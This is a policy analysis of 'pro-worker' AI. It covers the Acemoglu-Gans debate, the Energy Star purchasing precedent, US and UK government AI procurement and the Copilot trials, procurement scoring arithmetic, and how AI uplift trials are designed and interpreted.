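Grants would pay for research on how AI can support sound decisions and learning. The paper cites the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues on this subject. The federal research budget is small compared with the private effort, and industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. But designing tests with people takes far less computing power than training a leading model, so a few billion dollars could fund a lot of this research.

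The prize proposal is modelled on competitions run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in which teams pursue a goal by their own methods. Acemoglu and colleagues worry that ordinary contracts, which specify the product in advance, would let officials pick winners before anyone knows what works. They point to China, where publicly backed firms compete fiercely and most fail, and doubt that American politics would tolerate so many subsidised failures.

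None of the four directions includes a test for which tools qualify. A prize in particular needs one, because its organiser has to announce a winner.

### Whether the definition is coherent

Gans's main objection is that the definition's aims conflict. Expanding workers' capabilities usually lets more people do the work, which makes the skill less scarce and lowers its price. Gans thinks an ordinary person would call a tool pro-worker if it gave skills to people who lacked them. By the paper's reasoning, it is ambiguous whether such a tool is pro-worker, and the same is true of education, which Gans describes as expertise-levelling. Universal schooling took away the advantage of the few who could read, but nobody calls it anti-worker.

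The definition isn't strictly contradictory, because demand for a skill can grow faster than the supply of people who have it, as happens when a technology creates new tasks. Gans's objection about levelling is stronger. Whether levelling is pro-worker depends on which workers are counted, and the paper's own figures on ride-hailing support this.

Acemoglu and colleagues say that employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, but the headcounts in their endnotes, 288,971 and 780,371, imply a rise of 170%. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Drivers' combined income, calculated as headcount multiplied by relative earnings, therefore rose by about 30% if employment grew by 60%, and more than doubled if it grew by 170%. Acemoglu and colleagues do not class ride-hailing as pro-worker, because it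 commodified drivers' knowledge and lowered their pay, but they acknowledge the gains to newcomers. A policy aimed at total earnings in the occupation might have subsidised ride-hailing apps, while a policy aimed at incumbents' earnings would have discouraged them.

### Whether anyone can steer, and towards what

The claim that institutions can influence what firms build is the least controversial of the three. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, but its share of the whole economy had grown for most of the twentieth century while automation advanced. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. These figures show that automation need not dominate, but they don't show that anyone chose this outcome. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans rejected the two economists' conclusions about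 AI but praised their earlier historical work on how political institutions allocate power and economic value.

Knowing which way to steer innovation is much harder, as the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in 2023 in Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers*, which criticised earlier work by Acemoglu and Johnson. Smith asks readers to imagine being in 1870, knowing all the inventions to come, from electricity to the aeroplane, and sorting them into those that would raise wages and those that would destroy jobs. They could name the trades at risk, such as looking after horses, but not the number or pay of the jobs that would replace them. An economic model would not help, because its predictions depend on quantities that nobody can estimate for a technology that does not exist yet. Even in 1970, with a century of data, isolating the effect of a single invention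 would have been daunting.

Smith's modern example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Six years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Smith argues that an expert panel would do no better and would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. Smith would rather strengthen unions and the welfare state, for instance with a profits tax that rises automatically when labour's share of income gets too low.

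The history of bank tellers shows how easily forecasts of which technologies will help or harm workers can go wrong. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), which builds on Gans's critique, describes how cash machines, though built to do tellers' work, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Tadepalli's *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026) adds that the iPhone, which nobody designed to replace tellers, later reduced the need for branches and tellers by making mobile banking possible.

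Tadepalli concludes that a tool's effect on labour depends on the economy, not on the tool itself. Fertiliser automates no farm task, but it reduces the demand for farm workers because people hardly eat more when food gets cheaper. This criticism applies directly to public purchasing, grants and prizes, which require somebody to certify that a particular tool is pro-worker. Nobody can do that without knowing how the rest of the economy will respond. Tadepalli does not make this criticism of the tax and bargaining proposals, but regards them as redistribution under a misleading name.

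Acemoglu has since defended steering on democratic grounds. In October 2026 he posted a series of questions about AI, and Gans answered each one. In the second question, as reproduced in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu argues that if a technology will shape a democratic society, democratic institutions should decide its direction. This is a good argument about who should choose, but voters can't foresee the effects of an invention any better than Smith's panel could.

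In reply to Acemoglu's first question, Gans objects that keeping AI within safe domains, as Acemoglu wants, would leave experimentation to a few people and slow discovery. If nobody can predict which tools will help, trying many of them and measuring the results is appealing. In a paper that month, Acemoglu himself called for "demonstration effects" to prove that the pro-worker approach works, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026).

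### What a metric would have to observe

Acemoglu and colleagues describe two apps that pose the hardest test for any such measurement. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest. It reads work orders, guides each worker through the tasks, and can play a video showing how to remove a grease stain. It also uses computer vision to check that the work meets the contract, and sends the cleaner back if it doesn't. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers.

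The economists guess that Companion and Flex differ little in their technology. They regard Companion as potentially pro-worker because its makers intend it to support autonomy, whereas Flex appears to serve central control. They admit they do not know which design works better, or whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Companion like Flex.

An uplift score would not distinguish an app that teaches cleaners to plan their work from one that makes them afraid to stop for lunch. If cleaners finish 20 rooms a shift unaided and 25 with either app, the uplift is five rooms in both cases.

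An evaluator could usefully measure how many rooms the cleaners finish after the app is gone. If those who used the first app still manage 24 and the others fall back to 20, the first group has learned something. The evaluator would also need to check whether the app lets a worker reject a prompt, whether a manager finds out, and whether rejecting it affects the worker's pay or job. Tracking staff turnover and injuries over several months would reveal problems that a one-day trial misses.

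Intention is not observable, and the same software could pass at one employer and fail at another, so the test should cover the app together with the employer's rules. A trial could install identical software at randomly chosen sites. At half of them, only the cleaner would see the completion checks, while at the rest managers could use the checks for discipline. The difference in results would measure the effect of the monitoring. A public buyer could then write the better rule into its contract, and would have to check later that the employer followed it.

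The paper's other examples are easier to measure. In 2024, a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converted speech to text and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could handle calls with customers. These couriers had been getting more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and they then outperformed their hearing colleagues. In this case, an assistive metric based on ordinary business records shows that the tool clearly helped its users.

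Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call More Like This, a search tool for American patent examiners, pro-worker if it lets examiners make deeper comparisons with earlier inventions, but not if it merely speeds up what they already do. A trial could distinguish between these two effects by giving examiners the same applications and the same hours, with and without the tool, and counting the earlier patents they miss. But it could not show whether the patent office will later employ fewer examiners, which is what Tadepalli wants to know.

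Smith points out in a Noahpinion post that early experiments of this kind had already found that generative AI made workers more capable, but did little to show whether employers would hire more or fewer of them. Tadepalli, though critical, grants that expanding workers' capabilities is a feature of the technology. An assistive metric can measure only this half of the paper's definition, provided that it specifies the users and the conditions. A hospital that wants its nurses to make fewer mistakes can buy on the basis of such a metric without forecasting wages, but a government that wants to raise nurses' pay cannot rely on it, because it does not measure pay.

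### The premise that AGI is distant

Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they could not rule out AGI but believed it was distant. They also argued that AI would usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because an automatic system must be nearly flawless, while a tool that helps a person, such as a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful without being infallible. Acemoglu held to this view in June, telling Fortune (2026) that very large productivity gains from automation would need something close to AGI.

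Since then, the growth in METR's time horizons and AI's results in mathematics have weakened the premise that AGI is far away. An institution that plans its spending on that premise is now taking a considerable risk, even though the leading models fall short on Epoch AI's office tasks.

The need for near-flawless output is also less of an obstacle where software can check the work, as it can with a formal proof or much computer code, because the machine can try repeatedly and discard its failures without a person watching. The stethoscope argument still has force where checking needs judgment. But a stethoscope does not make diagnoses of its own, so its user cannot make its results worse in the way that users of a stronger AI system can.

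AI progress also makes it harder to tell whether the shortage of pro-worker tools is a market failure. The paper concedes that firms expecting AGI soon would see little point in such tools. If those firms are right, the shortage partly reflects a sensible forecast, and a subsidy would pay for products that soon become obsolete. Suppose a tool has the same chance of becoming obsolete each year. Its expected life in years is one divided by that chance, so a 10% annual risk gives ten years of use and a 50% risk gives two. A tool that costs as much as three years of its benefits is a good investment at a 10% risk and a loss at 50%.

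Acemoglu and colleagues answer that it is foolish to treat AGI as certain and society should build for several possible futures. That is a sound reason to keep investing in assistive AI, but it favours projects that pay back quickly and tests that a buyer can afford to repeat with each new model. It also favours work where the law or the public will require a person to be responsible even if the machine does better alone. This may well include much of the teaching and medical care that governments already pay for.

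## Government purchasing, from Energy Star computers to AI contracts

A government that wants AI to help workers can start with the software it buys for its own staff. The United States has influenced an industry this way before. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Energy Star label for computers that saved electricity, and in April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that qualified. By 1995 nearly three-quarters of the computers shipped in the country met the standard. Many of them still ran all night, because the label certified only what a computer could do and not how offices used it.

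### A test with nobody at the keyboard

EPA (1992) estimated that 30 to 40% of the country's personal computers were left running through nights and weekends. Laptops could already cut their power when idle to save battery, and desktop makers could have used the same idea, but they did not think customers wanted it. According to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012), one major manufacturer considered adding low-power states to its main product line, but its marketing department advised against it.

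A computer or monitor qualified for the EPA's Energy Star label if it could enter a low-power "sleep" state of 30 watts or less, about 70% below normal use, after a period of inactivity. Johnson and Zoi (1992), in *Energy Star Computers*, explain why the EPA chose this test over two alternatives. A cap on each machine's power would have favoured less capable computers and ignored the hours they spent idle, when most of the waste occurred. A limit on energy per user would have covered the idle hours, but the EPA would have needed to know how long people worked, how often they walked away and how they changed the settings, and manufacturers had little control over any of this. Johnson and Zoi thought such a limit would be difficult to define and even more difficult to verify.

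An engineer could run that test alone, so it was a standalone test. Measuring energy per user would have required including a person, and the EPA dropped that metric for much the same reasons that assistive metrics are rare today. Johnson and Zoi acknowledged one flaw in the sleep test, which was that it could give the label to a high-power computer with a sleep state and deny it to a low-power computer without one. They expected this to matter little because few buyers would be choosing between such different machines.

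### The 1993 order

Eight manufacturers with 35% of US sales signed up when Energy Star launched in June 1992. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues recall in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that the rest of the industry paid little attention until Clinton's order, after which participation rose "almost overnight".

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), took effect after 180 days. From then on, every personal computer, monitor and printer an agency bought had to meet the Energy Star requirements, and the supplier had to ship it with the sleep feature switched on. Agencies had to treat these requirements as conditions of purchase, not as one factor in scoring bids. The head of an agency could grant exemptions case by case, for instance if no suitable model was on sale or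 the qualifying ones cost much more. The agency then had to report its exempted purchases each year to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the federal government.

The Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012) gives the share of US shipments that met the standard:

| Year | Computers | Monitors | Printers |
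|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 41% | 19% | 80% |
| 1994 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 1995 | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| 1998 | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| 1999 | 47% | 48% | 100% |
| 2000 | 86% | 95% | 100% |

EPA (1994) reported that by October 1994 the programme had grown from 150 participants to more than 500, which accounted for about 85% of US desktop sales. By the end of that year, buyers could choose from over 2,000 qualifying models.

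The order probably sped up a change that had already begun, but it is hard to say by how much. Agencies had until mid-October 1993 to comply, yet 80% of the printers and 41% of the computers shipped that year already qualified. Some manufacturers may have been preparing for the deadline, but others had signed up before it was set. Monitors are better evidence of the order's effect, since their qualifying share rose from 19% to 93% in two years. There was no similar market without an order for comparison, and some of Harris's co-authors worked for the federal programme that promotes such purchasing.

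The sudden drop in 1999 probably reflects a stricter specification. The EPA revised its limits several times and eventually lowered the sleep allowance for computers and monitors from 30 watts to 2 or less. Without such revisions, nearly every product would carry the label, and buyers could not use it to choose between them. A minimum score for AI systems would soon have the same problem if it were never raised.

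The federal government was the largest buyer of computers in the world but a small part of the American market. Harris and Johnson, in *Potential Energy, Cost, and CO2 Savings from Energy-Efficient Government Purchasing*, put its share of national sales at 3 to 5% for lighting and office equipment. Manufacturers responded anyway, partly because they expected other public and private buyers to follow the federal lead, and partly because the technology already existed and added little to the cost of a machine.

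The method worked again on a smaller scale in 2001, when President Bush told agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt on standby, or the lowest-standby products available. There was no existing label for this, so the Energy Department had to create the measurement. Its staff agreed on a definition and a test method with manufacturers, chose about 20 types of product, and opened a public database where suppliers could list their models. In its first year the database grew from 80 products by six manufacturers to nearly 1,500 by 27. Harris and colleagues hoped that seeing rivals' figures in rank order would push manufacturers to compete. They estimated that a low-standby design typically added zero to one dollar to the cost of a device.

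### Computers that stayed awake

About ten years after Clinton's order, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory walked through offices, schools and medical buildings after hours and recorded which machines were on. Webber, Roberson and colleagues report in *After-hours Power Status of Office Equipment in the USA* that people had switched off 36% of the 1,453 desktop computers. Only 6% of the remaining 930 or so were asleep, which left nearly 900 running at full power. An office where 6% of the computers left on go to sleep gets 6% of the overnight saving their ratings imply.

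Most of the problem lay outside the hardware. When a computer was switched off, 96 to 98% of the attached monitors went to sleep, as promised on the label. Only 53% did when they needed a signal from a running computer. Some operating systems, including Windows NT, effectively prevented computers from sleeping, and background network traffic kept others awake. Sleeping computers could also miss important network activity, which gave organisations a reason to disable the feature. The researchers do not present their buildings as a representative sample, but ENERGY STAR later conceded that people were not using the sleep features extensively.

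Clinton's order had addressed part of the problem by requiring suppliers to ship machines with the feature active and telling agencies to cover it in computer training. This wasn't enough, and in 2001 the EPA began a separate campaign, with free software that let network administrators control the settings centrally. Within four years, participants had 6.4 million monitors under power management. Computers were more difficult until Microsoft removed many of the technical obstacles in later versions of Windows. In 2007, fourteen years after agencies had to start buying equipment with the feature, another presidential order required them to use it. By 2012, about 95% of office monitors and 25% of office desktops had power management enabled.

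An AI assistant can likewise do well in the supplier's demonstration and then fail when it has to work with an agency's old databases, security rules and overworked staff. A purchasing test would therefore have to run on the agency's own systems and continue for some months after installation.

### What US agencies require when they buy AI

The main rules on federal AI purchasing come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), on buying it. The General Services Administration (GSA) has since added a shared testing platform, an agreement on measurement methods and a standard contract clause.

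| Instrument | What it requires or measures | Does it score staff working with the tool? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Realistic testing, impact assessment and monitoring of "high-impact" AI | Not required | Issued April 2025 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Measurable outcomes in contracts and active monitoring by the agency | Optional | Issued April 2025 |
| USAi | Usage data and comparison of AI models | No published score | Open to all agencies since August 2025 |
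| CAISI agreement with GSA | Methods for evaluating AI in users' workflows | Possible | Signed March 2026 |
| GSA contract clause | Data protection, notice of model changes, tests by the buyer | Optional | In effect since 19 October 2026 |

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the OMB rules. Before an agency uses AI for a high-impact purpose, it must test the system in realistic conditions, document the expected benefit, and have someone within the agency who is independent of the project review the assessment. The purchasing memorandum calls for quality-assurance surveillance plans, which define measurable outcomes for a contract and specify how officials will check them. An agency could choose "errors per hundred claims when clerks use the tool" as an outcome, but it could equally choose response time or the number of active users.

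The USAi platform lets federal employees try chat assistants, code generation and document summaries from several AI models before their agency buys anything. GSA offers it to agencies for free, with dashboards and usage analytics. These can show that a department opened the chat assistant 10,000 times in a month, but not whether its letters improved. The platform could support a good trial because it has many users, several competing models and a log of who used what. An agency could randomly assign models to its staff, then have reviewers grade a sample of their work without knowing which model each person used.

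The closest match to this idea is an agreement that GSA signed on 18 March 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways of evaluating performance "within real-world user workflows" on USAi. The partners also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, did not announce a date, a budget or any plan to compare employees with and without a tool. A workflow evaluation could still consist of running a model through typical office tasks without a person involved.

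GSA's contract clause, by contrast, is meant to protect government data that large language models process. GSA published a first draft in January 2026 and a much revised one in June. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the June draft required everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the service provider, to attest that they had met the clause's requirements. It also restricted what they could do with the data and required the contractor to notify GSA of material changes to the model. The draft exempted language models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so it might not have covered some of the assistants that office workers use most.

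GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

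The clause could make a performance score easier to obtain, though it doesn't set one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the clause requires notice of a model change and also gives the buyer access to the successor to run its own tests. Zava recommends the same structure to private companies, because customers need to know whether the replacement is any good as well as when the old model will disappear. An agency could use the testing period for the kind of comparison that *Cyborg evals* proposes, in which half of a team uses the new model and half uses the old one.

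### Whether agencies already have the legal authority

Ho and colleagues argue that existing laws already give agencies the mandate and authority to evaluate AI systems in use. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results against a baseline and use a balanced set of indicators. The Evidence Act requires them to plan how they will learn what works, and procurement law links major purchases to testing and performance measurement.

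Ho and colleagues are dissatisfied with the usual methods: benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), impact assessments and audits. All of these lack a control group, so they cannot establish what a system causes, including any uplift. A benchmark may show that a diagnostic model is accurate, but not whether hospitals that install it make fewer wrong diagnoses. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to add pilots, randomised trials and continuing quality checks. A control group is also fairer to AI, because it compares the system with what people actually achieve, mistakes included.

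A buyer can easily agree to terms that prevent it from testing what it buys. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly accepted a licence for a generative AI platform that barred any "test or review" of the product, even though the school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI. The supplier dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, which suggests that other customers might get such terms removed by asking. A federal agency that accepted a similar ban for a high-stakes system would be in conflict with OMB's requirements.

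The record of the 1993 act is less encouraging. Ho and colleagues report that some agencies treated it as paperwork and set targets they knew they could reach. Later surveys found that only a minority of federal programmes had undergone a recent evaluation. Even when an agency reports a measure faithfully, the measure can leave out something important. The Social Security Administration plans to cut the processing time for initial disability claims to 215 days, partly through automation, but its performance plan has no measure of how accurate the automated tools are. Staff could therefore meet the target by approving a tool's mistakes more quickly.

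The legal argument is convincing, but the laws mostly permit agencies to run good trials and give them little incentive to do so. An official who runs a rigorous trial may discover that an expensive purchase doesn't work, whereas without a trial the failure might never come to light. Ho and colleagues recognise independence and money as the central difficulties. They also note that the most specific requirements, those in the OMB memoranda, rest on executive authority, so each administration can rewrite or withdraw them. The second Trump administration did this with the Biden administration's purchasing memorandum within months.

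### The UK's Copilot trials

The British government has gone further than the US government in asking its employees what an AI assistant does for them. In the last three months of 2024, it gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a chat assistant to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial, reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour workday. Participants estimated the savings themselves, and the trial had no randomized control group.

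The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 Copilot licences over the same period, using a diary study, interviews and a small set of observed tasks. Users reported saving time, especially on written work, but the department found no robust evidence that this made them more productive. In the observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than people without it, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Too few people took part in these tasks for the exact differences to mean much.

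The Department for Work and Pensions, which administers benefits, surveyed staff with and without licences. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, it estimated that licence holders saved about 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this a better design than only asking users what they gained, but the department did not assign the licences at random, and the time estimates came from the staff themselves.

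| Trial | Scale | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 staff | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | Diaries, interviews, observed tasks | Time savings, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Work and Pensions | Licence holders and colleagues without licences | Survey estimates with statistical adjustment | About 19 minutes saved a day |

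People are poor judges of what their computers do for them. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them a fifth faster, but it had made them slower. Office workers also misjudge Energy Star's sleep settings. In a field test of 407 office desktops reported by the California Energy Commission (2021), more than 56% of users said their computer's sleep settings were on, but researchers found them on in 13% of the machines. If office workers are so often wrong about a setting they could look up in a menu, their estimates of how long an email would have taken without Copilot deserve little confidence.

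Even an accurate count of minutes saved would not measure the quality of the work or what the employee did with the time. A briefing written in half the time may contain an error that takes a colleague an afternoon to fix. An employee who saves 26 minutes produces more if they spend them on another case, but may produce no more if they spend them checking Copilot's work. One would expect the Business and Trade result if many of the reported minutes went on checking and fixing work, or were never saved.

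The government could have obtained much stronger evidence from the same 20,000 people by giving Copilot to a random half in October and the rest in January. It could then have compared the two groups on records that departments already keep, such as cases closed or errors found in review. With 10,000 people in each group, and a usable measure for everyone, the margin of error would have been about 0.03 standard deviations. The average uplift in the 2026 review of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues was 0.53, so even a twentieth of that effect would have been close to detectable.

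There is no public sign that any of the three results changed a contract. For that to happen, officials would need to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result, such as by renewing fewer licences or paying a lower price. A survey that comes after the purchase gives Microsoft little reason to improve Copilot's work in Excel if a bad result has no consequences.

### How much an assistive score must count

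When several suppliers compete for a contract, officials often score each bid on criteria such as price, security and technical quality, then add up the scores using weights published beforehand. An assistive score could be one of these criteria. The weight it would need to change which bid wins depends on how far apart the bids are on the other criteria.

Suppose the benefits office from the opening example invites bids from System A, with its uplift of 15 claims in 100, and System B, with its uplift of 20. On all other criteria together, A gets 88 points out of 100 and B gets 80, since A is cheaper and does better alone. The office awards 100 points for the highest uplift and scores the other bid in proportion, so B gets 100 for uplift and A gets 75. If w is the weight on uplift, a bid's total is:

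Total = (1 − w) × other points + w × uplift points

| Weight on uplift | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.7 | 82.0 | A |
| 20% | 85.4 | 84.0 | A |
| 25% | 84.8 | 85.0 | B |
| 40% | 82.8 | 88.0 | B |

B wins when w, the weight on uplift, exceeds D / (D + G), where D is A's lead on the other criteria and G is B's lead on uplift. Here D is 8 and G is 25, so the threshold is 24%. An office that gave uplift a token weight of 5 or 10% would pay for a trial and still buy A.

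How the office converts uplift into points matters as much as the weight. Unaided clerks get 60 claims in 100 right, so a system could add at most 40. If the office awarded 100 points for that maximum, A would get 37.5 and B would get 50. B's lead on uplift would be only 12.5 points, and the weight needed to change the winner would rise to 39%, even though the systems and clerks were the same.

Another drawback of scoring in proportion to the best bid is that the gap between scores depends on the unaided group. If the office had recruited weaker clerks who got 50 claims right unaided but still reached 75 with A and 80 with B, the uplifts would be 25 and 30. A would then get 83 points instead of 75, even though it would still be five claims behind B. A fixed scale, such as two points per additional claim, avoids this. The unaided score cancels out when one uplift is subtracted from the other,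 so the office doesn't need an unaided group to choose between A and B.

The office must also be able to defend its decision if the losing supplier challenges it. If clerks' scores have a standard deviation of 10 claims and 20 clerks try each system, the 95% interval for B's five-claim advantage is roughly −1 to 11. System A's supplier could fairly argue that the trial had not shown a difference. With 50 clerks on each system, the interval is about 1 to 9, and B's lead is reasonably secure. A trial with 100 clerks would be large for one benefits office but small for a national agency, so agencies have reason to share trials and publish the results.

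Officials could also follow the 1993 order and require a minimum score for eligibility. A minimum of 18 additional claims would exclude System A at any price. This rule is easy to explain, but it is risky when the measurement is noisy, since a system with a true uplift of 17 would sometimes pass and one with 19 would sometimes fail. Energy Star's inspectors could use a strict limit because a power meter gives nearly the same reading every time.

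### The size of public demand

Nobody can say precisely how much governments spend on AI. Harris and Johnson struggled to count even federal purchases of office equipment, because agencies bought so much of it separately or through contractors. AI is probably harder to count, since it often arrives inside other software. GSA oversees more than $110 billion a year in contracts, but that figure covers goods and services of every kind. Ho and colleagues cite 1,700 federal uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 41% of agencies were running small pilots and only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes.

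In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million over about a year. That same month, OpenAI reported annual revenue of $10 billion, projected from current sales. The contract was worth at most 2% of a year's revenue, and it was for defence prototypes, not assistants for office staff.

That share is not far below the 3 to 5% of office equipment sales that went to the federal government in the Energy Star years, so its small size does not by itself rule out influence. The bigger difference is in what the government would be asking for. A sleep state cost manufacturers very little, used technology they already had, and did not conflict with what their other customers wanted. Making an assistant better for its users may take years of research, and many private customers are paying for systems that work without users.

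Public agencies can offer companies more than money. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. A company that charges so little must expect some other benefit, such as later sales, a prestigious customer or employees who get used to its software. In return, an agency could ask for terms such as the right to run a randomised trial and publish the results.

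The money from a large contract is enough to pay for measurement. If a supplier keeps 20% of a $200 million contract as profit (a margin invented for illustration), it could spend up to $40 million to win the contract without losing money. That would easily cover trials with thousands of employees and a redesign of how the assistant presents its answers, but very little of the training of a new leading model. Government purchasing is therefore more likely to improve warnings about uncertain answers, links to sources, default settings and other parts of the product between the model and its user than to change what kind of model a company builds.

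## Evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and NIST

The British government judged Copilot largely by how much time civil servants thought it saved them. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the kind of randomised trial those evaluations lacked, though with members of the public and on different tasks. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked people to try AI applications and rate them. Governments already test people using AI, but mostly to find out what could go wrong.

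### The UK workplace pilot

AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot with 500 participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. To find tasks that many jobs share, the researchers used O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. It sorts general work activities into four categories: taking in information, mental processes, producing work and interacting with others. The researchers chose the activity in each category that occurs in the most occupations, then designed a realistic task for it that needed no specialist knowledge.

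AISI randomly assigned both the tasks and access to a leading language model from early 2025. All participants received a short tutorial. AI graders marked the answers against a rubric for each task, and people marked a sample as a check. On average, participants with AI scored 25% more points and earned 61% more points per minute. The two groups' working times did not differ significantly.

| Work activity | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
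|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | not significant | not significant |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices | +23% | not significant | not significant |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Interpreting information for others | not significant | −42% | +102% |
| All four | +25% | not significant | +61% |

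"Not significant" here means that AISI could not tell whether there was an effect, not that it found none. AISI made its estimates on a logarithmic scale, so the overall gains in points and in points per minute imply that people with AI took about 22% less time (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78). The sample was too small to distinguish that difference from zero. If each participant did one task, each group had about 62 people per task, and the margin of error was roughly 0.35 standard deviations. AISI could easily have missed a moderate effect.

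AISI attributes the lack of uplift on the planning task to its being open-ended, since the other three tasks had definite answers for the AI to find. This is plausible, but human and AI graders also agreed least on that task, and inconsistent marking makes a real difference harder to detect. The points-per-minute figure is also limited because it treats 10 points in five minutes as equal to 20 points in ten, which would not satisfy an employer who needs the whole answer to be right.

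The four activities occur in all 412 occupational groups that British statisticians use, although AISI warns that gains on isolated tasks may not add up to gains across a whole job. The pilot tested only one model, so it cannot rank products. But its design already meets the conditions for comparing them, because every participant came from the same pool and worked on the same set of tasks under the same rules. AISI would only have to add a second group that uses a different product.

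AISI also plans to run AI agents on these tasks with minimal human input, to estimate which tasks, and therefore which occupations, are exposed to automation. The results would also provide the score for AI alone, which is needed to calculate synergy and which most studies of generative AI lack. For that calculation, AISI would have to run the agents on the same model that the participants used. A newer agent might beat people who had a model from early 2025, but that would show how fast models had improved, not whether the people had contributed anything.

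### Trials of dangerous help

The workplace pilot is unusual for AISI, whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists uplift studies among its methods, alongside trials of how AI affects its users, such as by making them emotionally dependent. In one uplift study, non-experts tried to write a workable plan for a virology procedure. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with leading AI models as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 54% of the AI group would have.

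AISI also commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial of 157 people of varying skill, half of whom had AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and mostly found no statistically significant uplift. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical experience, but the researchers call the evidence for this pattern limited.

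The largest public trial of this kind in biology was run outside government. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from three companies. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

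Computer-based tests had suggested that AI helped novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The two experiments used different people and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of moving from computer tasks to laboratory work. But laboratory work also takes manual skill, and both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource. An institution that measures AI's help with office work could similarly overestimate it by scoring only written output.

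### Using the same method to measure useful help

Uplift is calculated the same way whether the help is dangerous or beneficial, so a hospital could run the same kind of trial with nurses calculating doses, though several design choices would have to change.

A safety official worries about the highest uplift that the data allow. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues offers some reassurance, because AI probably doesn't multiply success by more than about 2.6, the upper end of the interval. A buyer cares more about the lower end, 0.74, which means that the product might make its users less successful. The trial therefore gives a buyer almost no reason to buy.

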